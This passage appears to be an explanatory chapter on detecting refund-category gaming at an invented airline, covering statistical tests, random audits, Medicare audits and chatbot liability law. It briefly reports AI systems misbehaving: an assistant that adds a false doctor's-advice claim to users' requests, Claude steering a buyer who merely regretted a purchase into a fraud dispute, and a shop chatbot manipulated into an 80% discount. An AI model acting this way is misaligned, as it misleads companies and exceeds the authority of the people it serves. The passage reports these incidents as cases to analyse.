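A healthy customer who claims to have had flu since Tuesday passes every check in that chain and gets the refund. The airline can still look for such lies afterwards. It needs to know whether customers are gaming the category at all and, if so, which ones. Totals can show whether customers are gaming it without identifying anyone, as they did for the German birth weights.

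### Counting cases on either side of a cut-off

Gaming is easiest to see where a number decides the outcome. Suppose the airline charges $50 to carry a pet that weighs less than 7.5 kilos and $150 for a heavier one, and owners type in the weight when they book. Pets don't suddenly become rarer at 7.5 kilos, so if owners report honestly, bookings just above that weight should be about as common as bookings just below it. The standard check is the density test from *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007).

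1. Divide the weights into narrow bands, with 7.5 kilos as the border between two of them, and count the bookings in each band.
2. Fit one smooth curve to the bands below the cut-off and another to the bands above it, giving nearby bands more weight.
3. Extend both curves to 7.5 kilos and read off their heights in bookings per kilo, f₋ from below and f₊ from above.
4. Calculate θ = ln(f₊ / f₋), which is zero if there is no break.
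5. Compare θ with its standard error, which is roughly √[(24/5) × (1/(h·f₊) + 1/(h·f₋))], where h is how many kilos of data each curve uses.

If the curves reach 600 bookings per kilo at the cutoff from below and 300 from above, and each is fitted to bookings within two kilos of the cutoff, then θ is −0.69 with a standard error of 0.11. Chance would very rarely produce a break that large. With a tenth as many bookings, the standard error would be 0.35, and the same break would be only just distinguishable from chance.

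McCrary tried the test on the US House of Representatives. As he expected, he found a break in roll-call votes, where leaders can count their supporters beforehand, but not in election results, where candidates can't control their exact share of the vote.

Finding no break at the cut-off is only weak evidence against manipulation. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 manipulation tests on data from 36 published studies, and in over 44% of them the data couldn't rule out a 50% upward jump at the cut-off. Fitzgerald recommends that analysts assume a sizeable break until the data show that any break is negligible. A small service may never have enough cases to show this.

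### Estimating how many people moved

A bunching estimate measures roughly how many people crossed the cut-off. Emmanuel Saez developed the method for points where a tax rate changes, and Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem extended it to notches. The airline would set aside the weights near the cut-off, fit a smooth curve to the rest, and extend the curve across the excluded range to estimate how many pets should fall there.

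| Weight | Expected bookings | Actual bookings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 7.5 kilos | 700 | 900 | +200 |
| 7.5 to 9 kilos | 650 | 450 | −200 |

The surplus below the cut-off matches the shortfall above it, so about 200 owners probably understated their pets' weight, costing the airline $20,000. If there had been a shortfall but no surplus, a better explanation would be that owners of heavier pets had left them at home or flown with another airline. Rounding can also create a surplus innocently. If the cut-off were "8 kilos or less", many owners would round to 8 without considering the fee.

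People who don't respond to a cut-off also help show how much manipulation could grow. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem studied Pakistan's income tax, where earning slightly more than a threshold could leave someone with less money after tax. They found sharp bunching below the thresholds, but also many taxpayers just above them, who would have kept more money by earning slightly less. The published version, *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, uses those taxpayers to estimate how much larger the response would be without frictions such as not knowing the rule. At the airline, 450 owners gave a true weight that cost them $100. Some were honest and some had probably never noticed the cut-off, so the figure of 200 could grow as more owners learn about it.

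Analysts can also use bunching to compare two rules. Best, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2014) used it to study Pakistani companies, which pay tax on either profit or turnover, whichever tax is larger. A company can hide profit by overstating its costs, but doing so doesn't reduce a tax on turnover. The researchers estimate that taxing turnover cuts evasion by up to 60–70% of corporate income.

### When the categories have no order

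"Illness" and "change of plans" don't lie on a scale, so there is no curve to fit. The airline could run a density test on the dates customers give for the start of their illness, but the result wouldn't show whether they were lying. The airline's published rule requires the illness to begin after booking, and the test would certainly find a break there, with hardly any illnesses beginning just before the customer booked. The same break would appear if everybody told the truth, because people who are already ill seldom book flights.

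The mix of categories is more useful. Suppose illness claims rise from 1,900 to 2,200 in the month after the airline publishes its rule, while total cancellations stay at 10,000. The illness share has risen 3 points, from 19% to 22%, with a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so the rise isn't chance. "Change of plans" must have lost 300 cases, which suggests that customers switched category. If that category had held steady and the total had grown by 300, the new claims would more likely have come from people who hadn't bothered to cancel before.

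Switching still doesn't prove that a customer is lying. Some ill customers may have filed under the wrong label until they read the definition, or more customers may be ill because it is flu season.

Data collected where nothing was at stake can help with the second problem. Camacho and Conover used household surveys this way in Colombia. The airline could ask customers with flexible tickets why they cancelled. Those tickets are refundable for any reason, so these customers gain nothing by saying they are ill. Suppose 5 in every 1,000 flexible bookings end in a cancellation for illness, compared with 9.5 in every 1,000 ordinary ones. With 200,000 ordinary bookings a month, the airline would expect 1,000 illness claims but receive 1,900, an estimated surplus of 900.

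The airline should divide by bookings, not cancellations. Healthy customers with ordinary tickets get nothing for cancelling and may not turn up, so ill people would make up a larger share of those who cancel even if nobody lied. Business travellers probably buy more of the flexible tickets, and if they are younger and healthier than other passengers, part of the surplus is real illness. Comparing changes in the two rates over time is safer than comparing their levels, since a flu season should raise both.

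The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, monitors its own category mix by forecasting how much private plans' risk scores will rise through coding alone. It expected an average rise of 2.45% for 2027 (CMS, 2026). The forecast is a useful warning for budgeting, but like the studies of upcoding, it doesn't separate fuller coding from false coding.

### Signs in individual cases

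Near-identical accounts can expose manipulation, as the 45,000 matching interviews in the Colombian files did, but coincidence produces more matches among refund claims than people expect. The airline's 1,900 illness claims form about 1.8 million pairs. If two unrelated claims have a one in 100,000 chance of agreeing on every recorded detail, about 18 pairs will match in an ordinary month. Families and tour groups also catch the same stomach bug on the same day. The airline should compare facts rather than wording, since similar wording may only mean that two customers used the same AI assistant.

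Repeated attempts are stronger evidence of manipulation if the customer's story changes. If a customer gives "change of plans" as the reason, learns that it pays nothing, and returns an hour later claiming to have flu, the airline has good reason to be suspicious. To detect this, the airline has to keep abandoned conversations and link them by booking number, because a customer can open a new chat or a new account. But sometimes the first story is the false one, for example because the customer was at first too embarrassed to mention a psychiatric crisis.

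A contradiction between a claim and the records is usually better evidence than anything in the claim's text. Code can check the records that exist when the customer makes the claim, but some of the most useful ones arrive later. If a passenger gets a refund on Thursday for an illness that confines them to bed, then flies to another city with the same airline on Friday, the claim looks false. The airline should run its comparisons again a week or two after payment. It should also check who was ill, since the patient may have been a child on the same booking.

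Clusters of similar claims matter because one adviser can be behind hundreds of them. If 19% of all cancellations cite illness, a travel agent who files 40 cancellations should have seven or eight that do, and one who has 30 needs a closer look. But an airline that flags the most extreme 5% of 500 agents will flag 25 even if all are honest, and an agency that arranges travel for hospital patients will always look extreme. An AI assistant can also create a cluster by adding "advised by a doctor not to fly" to every request. Its users may not know it did so, in which case the airline has found a faulty product rather than many dishonest customers.

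### Why polished writing proves little

A fluent, well-organised claim may have been written with AI, but honest customers also use AI because they write badly, lack time, don't speak the airline's language or are ill. Suppose 1,000 ill customers and 900 liars claim illness, and 60% of the ill customers and 70% of the liars use AI to write their claims. A detector that identified AI writing without error would flag 600 true claims and 630 false ones. About 51% of the flagged claims would be false, compared with 47% of all illness claims, so a flag would barely help the airline identify false claims.

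Real detectors make mistakes, and they make more of them on some groups' writing than on others'. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average the detectors labelled 61% of them as AI-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the figure fell to about 12%, so the detectors flagged people's own writing more often than the versions an AI had edited. Detectors and language models have both changed a great deal since 2023, so those exact rates are out of date. Even a better detector would only help establish whether a person or an AI wrote the text, and the airline needs to know whether somebody had the flu.

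### How many flags are right

Suppose the airline combines its better signals into a detector that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The probability that a flagged claim is false then depends on the share of customers who lie.

| False claims among 1,000 true ones | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 720 | 50 | 94% |
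| 90 | 72 | 50 | 59% |
| 9 | 7 | 50 | 13% |

The detector is equally good in every row. The number of wrong flags stays at 50 because the number of ill customers does, while the supply of liars to catch shrinks. In general, if π is the share of claims that are false, the share of flags that are correct is

0.8π / (0.8π + 0.05(1 − π))

As penalties and audits reduce lying, a flag that used to be right nineteen times in twenty ends up right little more than half the time, and staff who remember the old success rate will keep trusting it.

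A second signal helps only if it adds new information. If an agent uses a template for claims, the template explains both why a claim matches another and why the agent looks suspicious, so the two signals together are no stronger evidence of manipulation than one.

### Why some audits must be random

The table assumes that the airline knows the 80% and the 5%. It can't learn them from the flagged claims, because it never finds out about the lies it didn't flag. Auditing only flagged claims would also make customers seem more dishonest than they are, since 94% of those claims are false but only 47% of all illness claims are.

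The airline might try to estimate the share of false claims from the number of flags. With 770 flags in 1,900 claims, the flagged share is 40.5%, and (0.405 − 0.05) / 0.75 gives the correct answer of 47%. But if liars learn to avoid the signals, so that the detector catches only 40% of them, flags fall to 410 and the same formula gives 22%. The airline would then believe that fraud had halved, when the true share was still 47% and the liars had only become better at avoiding detection.

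Random audits avoid this because a liar's skill at avoiding flags doesn't affect the chance of selection. Say the airline draws 200 of the 1,900 illness claims by lot, checks them with doctors' offices, and finds that 95 are false. That is 47.5%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.475 × 0.525 / 200) = 0.069

or about 7 points either way. In money, the monthly loss is somewhere between $308,000 and $414,000. At $30 an audit, the estimate costs $6,000. The sample should also contain about 19 lies that the detector missed, and reading those is the best way to improve it.

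When lying is rarer, the margin of error shrinks in percentage points but grows relative to the rate itself. If 90 of 1,090 claims are false, the true rate is 8.3% and the margin is 3.8 points, so the airline can't tell a rate of 5% from one of 12%. If 200 audits find no lies, the rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

Some audits won't establish whether a claim is true. If 80 claims are false, 90 are true and 30 can't be settled because no doctor saw the patient, the share of false claims in the sample is between 40% and 55%. Leaving out the 30 would hide that range, and counting them as false would penalize people who were ill but didn't see a doctor.

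An airline that already audits claims at random to deter lying, at the rates worked out earlier, gets all this without extra audits. An airline that relies on a detector has to reserve some audits for this purpose, and will be tempted to use them on claims that look more suspicious.

### Medicare's audits of private plans

For well over a decade, Medicare has audited the diagnoses that private plans submit, but it has recovered very little money. CMS's *RADV Audits* describes how these Risk Adjustment Data Validation audits work. CMS reviews members' medical records for a past year and can take money back if the records don't support a diagnosis that raised the plan's payment. Because the audit compares codes with charts, it may reject a real diagnosis that was badly documented or accept a false one if the chart is wrong.

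How much CMS can recover from an audit depends on whether it extrapolates, which means applying the error found in a sample to everyone in the plan. If CMS checks 200 members of a 100,000-member plan and finds an average overpayment of $300, it can recover $60,000 for the sample or roughly $30 million for the plan. The early audits recovered money only for the samples. One list of CMS results totals $10.35 million, and AIS Health's *KHN Report Underscores Looming Issue of Extrapolation, FFS Errors in RADV Audits* (2022) gives an estimated $12 million for the audits of 2011 to 2013. By contrast, AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Update on Medicare Advantage RADV Audit Plans* cites federal estimates of about $17 billion a year in overpayments from unsupported diagnoses.

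CMS (2023) therefore issued a rule to extrapolate from payment year 2018 onwards. The rule also dropped an adjustment for errors in traditional Medicare's own records, and insurers objected. Mondaq's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* sets out their argument. To illustrate, suppose traditional Medicare's records list 1,000 people with diabetes, but only 900 have it, and each of them costs an extra $3,000. The average extra cost across everyone listed is $2,700, so CMS pays plans $2,700 per diagnosis. If a plan may keep the money only for people whose diabetes is confirmed, it gets $2,700 for each person who costs an extra $3,000.

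The arithmetic is right, but it ignores that traditional Medicare leaves some mild cases unrecorded, which raises the payment per diagnosis. The size of a fair adjustment therefore has to be determined from data. An airline could make the same mistake by comparing one travel agent's audited claims with everyone else's unaudited ones.

A federal court in Texas threw out the 2023 rule because CMS hadn't given proper notice and opportunity for comment. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Appeals Humana v. Becerra* (2025) reports that the government appealed in November 2025. The government's *Defendants Opening Brief* (2026) argues that the final rule followed logically from the proposal. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* explains that, because of the ruling, audits of about 550 contracts for 2019 had to go ahead without extrapolation.

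CMS tried again on November 16, 2026, with new audit changes inside a much larger fraud proposal. The agency expects the changes, if adopted, to bring in about $9 billion per payment year, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027 (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026). The proposal would also make private plans report providers they suspect of fraud (Vaidya, *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud*, 2026).

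*Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) reports that another auditor, the health department's inspector general, found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years at just two plans.

CMS is also slow to audit. It planned to begin its audits for 2020 in February 2026, and EY (2026) reports that CMS wants an AI tool to help its human coders review the records. An airline should audit within days of paying. If it waited six years, doctors' offices would have closed and customers would have forgotten when they were ill.

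Extrapolating from a sample would be of limited use to the airline. It could reasonably apply a sample's error rate to all the claims of a travel agent who filed 1,000, if the contract allowed it. But the 95 false claims in its random sample came from 95 different people, who owe it $38,000 in total. It can't recover the other $320,000 or so by billing everyone who claimed to have the flu.

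## Deciding what to do with suspected cases

An airline can't bill everyone who claimed to have the flu, but it still has to decide what to do with the 770 claims its detector flags in a month. Of these, 720 are false and 50 come from customers who were ill, and the two groups can behave the same way. A customer who switches from "change of plans" to a well-argued claim of illness may have invented the illness or may be correcting a category that was wrong the first time.

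### Gaming or self-advocacy

Suuz Martines paid thousands of dollars in advance to a spa that then closed, and her bank refused to refund her for months. ChatGPT suggested terms to use, documents to send and a script for a phone call. An approval letter came five days later, according to WSOC-TV's *'Amazing': Customer says AI helped her get refund* (2026). The station had also contacted the bank about her case, so the new wording may not have been the reason for the approval.

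In *Using AI to write complaint letters*, the consumer advocate Couch-Friedman (2026) describes a cruise passenger who regretted buying a $25,000 ring. She gave Anthropic's Claude her documents and her recollection of the sale. Because of how she framed the question, Claude concluded that she was a victim of fraud and told her to dispute the card payment. The card company put the charge on hold, although she had bought the ring willingly and still had it.

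A third customer reportedly spent an hour persuading a small British shop's chatbot to offer a discount and keep raising it until it reached 80%. The customer then placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the owner cancelled. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* takes this story from a Reddit post, so the details are uncertain.

One test is whether the category would still be right if the company knew every relevant fact. Martines passes, because she had paid for treatments that she could no longer get. The ring buyer fails on Couch-Friedman's account, because regretting a purchase isn't fraud. The discount fails too, because nothing about the customer or the order justified it. These answers don't depend on how the customer learned the right words.

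The test determines what the customer should receive, but deciding whether to penalize them also requires asking whether they knowingly gave false information. Someone who had a fever, recovered and never learned that recovery mattered should not get the refund, but hasn't lied. A customer with flu who forges a doctor's note because no doctor had a free appointment is in the right category, so the airline can reject the note and still pay if other evidence shows the illness.

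The test can't settle a case where the rule itself is unclear, as with the panic disorder, so the airline has no basis for calling such a claim gaming.

### What stricter rules cost honest people

The obvious response to gaming is to make the favourable category harder to reach, but honest people then have to meet the higher standard too. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) measures this as the "social burden", which is the smallest cost at which each deserving person can get a favourable decision, averaged over all deserving people.

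Suppose the airline scores illness claims from 0 to 100 for how well customers document them, and each extra point costs a customer $5 in time and fees. Five ill customers start with scores of 50, 54, 58, 62 and 66. If the airline requires 50, none of them has to spend anything. If it requires 55, the first needs five more points and the second needs one, so the average burden across all five is $6. At 60, the first three have to spend $50, $30 and $10, and the average burden is $18.

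Milli and colleagues prove that when people game a rule, any bar more accurate than the one that would be best without gaming also increases the social burden, meaning the effort deserving people must make to be accepted. To stop gamers, the institution has to raise the bar, and a higher bar never makes acceptance easier for deserving people. The proof assumes that looking more deserving always takes more effort and that the institution can change only its rule. An airline can also check some claims with doctors' offices, so it can catch more liars without asking every ill customer for more documents.

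They recommend a bar between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is most accurate when people game it. One of their examples is an organisation that distributes aid after a disaster. The people who most need help may find it very hard to improve their applications, but false claims use up resources that those same people need.

A higher bar can also burden some groups more than others. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs, so raising the bar widened the gap in burden between them. Milli and colleagues used real scores but assumed, rather than measured, how hard it is to raise a score by one point.

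Some people can also raise their scores more easily than others. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) uses the example of coaching for college entrance exams. Suppose a college wants students who would score at least 70 without coaching. Richer students can afford coaching that raises their scores by up to ten points, and poorer students can afford only enough for four. The right cut-off would be 80 for richer students and 74 for poorer ones. If the college has to use one cut-off for everybody and chooses 77, it admits richer students who would have scored 67 without coaching and rejects poorer students who would have scored 72.

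In their model, every sensible cut-off wrongly admits some people from the group that finds manipulation easier, wrongly excludes some people from the other group, or does both. It never makes the reverse mistakes. The same could happen with refunds if the airline rewarded detailed, well-documented accounts. A healthy customer with a good AI assistant might get a refund while an ill customer who writes poor English is refused one.

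Helping the disadvantaged group can leave it worse off. Suppose the college starts with a cut-off of 74, so that it rejects no qualified student. It then pays half the cost of coaching for poorer students, who can now add eight points, and raises the cut-off to 78. A poorer student with an uncoached score of 70 now buys eight points at half price instead of four at full price, and is no better off. One with 75 used to get in without coaching and now has to buy three points. Richer students also need four more points, so only the college gains. An airline that reimbursed customers for doctors' notes and then demanded more paperwork could also leave ill customers no better off, or worse off.

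Paperwork also causes eligible people to lose benefits. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of denials of US food assistance in 2023 were improper or lacked adequate notice. Some of those applicants probably didn't qualify and just got a poor explanation, so the figure isn't the share of denied applicants who were eligible. It also leaves out anyone who gave up before getting a decision.

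### Six responses, from mildest to most severe

A flag shouldn't lead directly to a refusal. If the airline refused every flagged claim, the 50 ill customers flagged by mistake would lose $20,000 a month. The policy would stop $288,000 of false refunds if 900 customers lied, but only about $2,800 if nine did. With nine liars, ill customers would lose about seven times what the airline saved.

It is better to start with a step that burdens an ill customer very little, and to require more evidence for each more serious step.

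| Response | Evidence needed | Cost to an ill customer |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a neutral question | A missing or unclear fact | About a minute |
| Request proof | A specific doubt that remains, or selection for a random audit | About $10, if proof is available |
| Send to a person | Conflicting evidence, no available proof or an unclear rule | A few days' wait |
| Refuse | Evidence in this case that the category is probably wrong | $400 |
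| Recover a refund | The same, and no mistake by the airline that led to the payment | $400, perhaps already spent |
| Penalise | Strong evidence of a deliberate lie, after a chance to reply | $800, with a $400 penalty |

In the month when 90 customers lie, the detector flags 72 of them, along with the 50 who are ill. The airline first asks all 122 a neutral question, such as "Who was ill, and are they still ill?" Suppose the answers clear 30 of the ill customers, for example because the person who later flew was the parent of a sick child on the same booking, and 12 liars also invent an answer good enough to be paid. The airline then asks the other 80 for permission to contact a doctor's office, and this confirms 15 of the 20 remaining true claims and none of the false ones.

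That leaves 65 claims, of which 60 are false. Refusing them all would now be right 92% of the time, but would still cost five ill customers $400 each. Before refusing a claim, staff should ask the customer for other evidence, such as a pharmacy receipt or a message telling an employer they were off sick. Compared with refusing all 122 claims at the start, the airline has paid $4,800 to liars and saved ill customers at least $18,000. These rates are invented, and an airline would have to measure its own.

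The airline has to word the question neutrally. "Are you sure you were ill?" accuses the customer, and "Were you still ill when you cancelled? You need to be for a refund" tells a liar what to write. The airline should also ask whenever a claim lacks this fact, not only when it suspects the customer.

The person who reviews a claim needs the authority to pay it, and should see the facts and their sources before the detector's result. Otherwise they may accept that result without judging the claim themselves.

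Even a 92% chance that a claim is false doesn't justify a penalty, because that figure describes the group and provides little information about the individual. Confirmation from a doctor's office that it never issued the customer's note is evidence about that customer. So is a boarding record from a day when the customer claimed to be in bed, once the airline has ruled out a mix-up between passengers. Blacklisting is also a penalty and should require the same evidence.

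### When the chatbot makes the mistake

A company may owe money because of what its own chatbot told a customer, even if the answer contradicts the company's rules. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him he could travel first and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the airline didn't accept applications after travel. Moffatt applied in time and sent a death certificate, but Air Canada refused to pay.

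In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal disagreed, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to be accurate, and the customer, Moffatt, had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer and lost money. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

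The invented airline could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose its front end tells a customer that a panic disorder counts as an illness, the customer gives up the seat, and the airline then refuses the refund. The customer has relied on the chatbot and lost $400, much as Moffatt did. The ruling helps someone who lied much less, because a chatbot's answer to a false story isn't a promise about the true facts. Hinojosa argues that companies should generally have to honour their chatbots' promises, but considers the 80% discount an easier case because of how the customer behaved.

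The tribunal also handled missing evidence sensibly. Air Canada offered no evidence of its own about what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that such evidence would not have helped the airline. It could do so because Air Canada was best placed to know the fare and did not sufficiently explain why it had left the evidence out. An airline could treat customers the same way, and count a missing doctor's note against them only if they could have got one and have no good reason for not having it.

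Later rulings mostly agree. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German case about a chatbot that wrongly called two cosmetic doctors medical specialists. In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors' company responsible, regardless of what data had gone into the chatbot. The company had since stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter, and the court took this as evidence that the company controlled the chatbot. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not yet final in June.

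Neither the Canadian nor the German decision comes from the country's highest court, and as of June 2026 DLA Piper knew of no similar US ruling. But California has passed a law, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached a different result when a chatbot gave a user the wrong location for a university campus and offered 100,000 yuan to back up its answer. The court held that the offer didn't bind the developer, according to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026). However, that user was asking a general chatbot about somebody else's university, whereas an airline's customer is asking the airline about its own refunds.

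### Rules on automated decisions

European Union law may prevent a company from leaving a serious refusal entirely to software. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so a decision about a small refund may fall outside it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers' interests in Brussels, describes the article as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. Companies that rely on either of those exceptions must let people ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

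In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the contract exception so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it (summarised in Taylor Wessing, 2025). The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that this would turn a ban with exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that a compromise text among member states appeared to drop the changes to the article's basic structure.

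EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on October 21, 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The next day, negotiations with the European Parliament had not yet begun, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Companies should therefore still plan for the existing Article 22.

The US constitutional right to due process restricts government agencies, not private airlines. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required a hearing before officials cut off a person's welfare payments. *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) required courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of a wrong decision, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interests, including cost. Ho and colleagues argue that an agency can't know the risk of a wrong decision unless it measures how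 often its system makes one, so using AI without measuring this probably violates due process.

Michigan's automated system accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and 93% of the accusations were wrong. A smaller share of the invented airline's flags are wrong, even in its worst month, when only nine customers lie. The airline's flags also lead only to a question rather than an accusation.

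### How strict to be

Strict enforcement protects the people who pay for false claims. Ho and colleagues cite an official estimate that fraud took $100 billion of US unemployment benefits during the pandemic, or about 11% of the total. At the invented airline, $360,000 a month comes to $1.80 for each of its 200,000 ordinary bookings, which honest passengers may pay through higher fares.

Lenient treatment protects people who explain themselves badly, perhaps because they are ill, embarrassed or writing in a second language. An ill customer who is wrongly refused a refund loses $400, which is more than 200 times what fraud adds to each booking. But slow payment doesn't by itself keep false claims out. For much of 2020, over a third of applicants to the pandemic unemployment programmes waited more than a month for their money, and fraud was still widespread.

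The best policy is probably to check claims rigorously, through random audits and direct checks with doctors, but to be slow to punish. The airline can give people the benefit of the doubt when it first questions a claim, provided that a proven lie has real consequences.

In every refusal, the airline should state which fact decided it and explain how the customer can correct that fact or send more evidence. A different member of staff should hear the appeal, and the airline should pay promptly if the customer is right. Even if few customers appeal, the refusals may still be unfair, because the people who explain themselves badly are probably also the least likely to appeal. The airline should therefore recheck a random sample of refusals, including those nobody has challenged.
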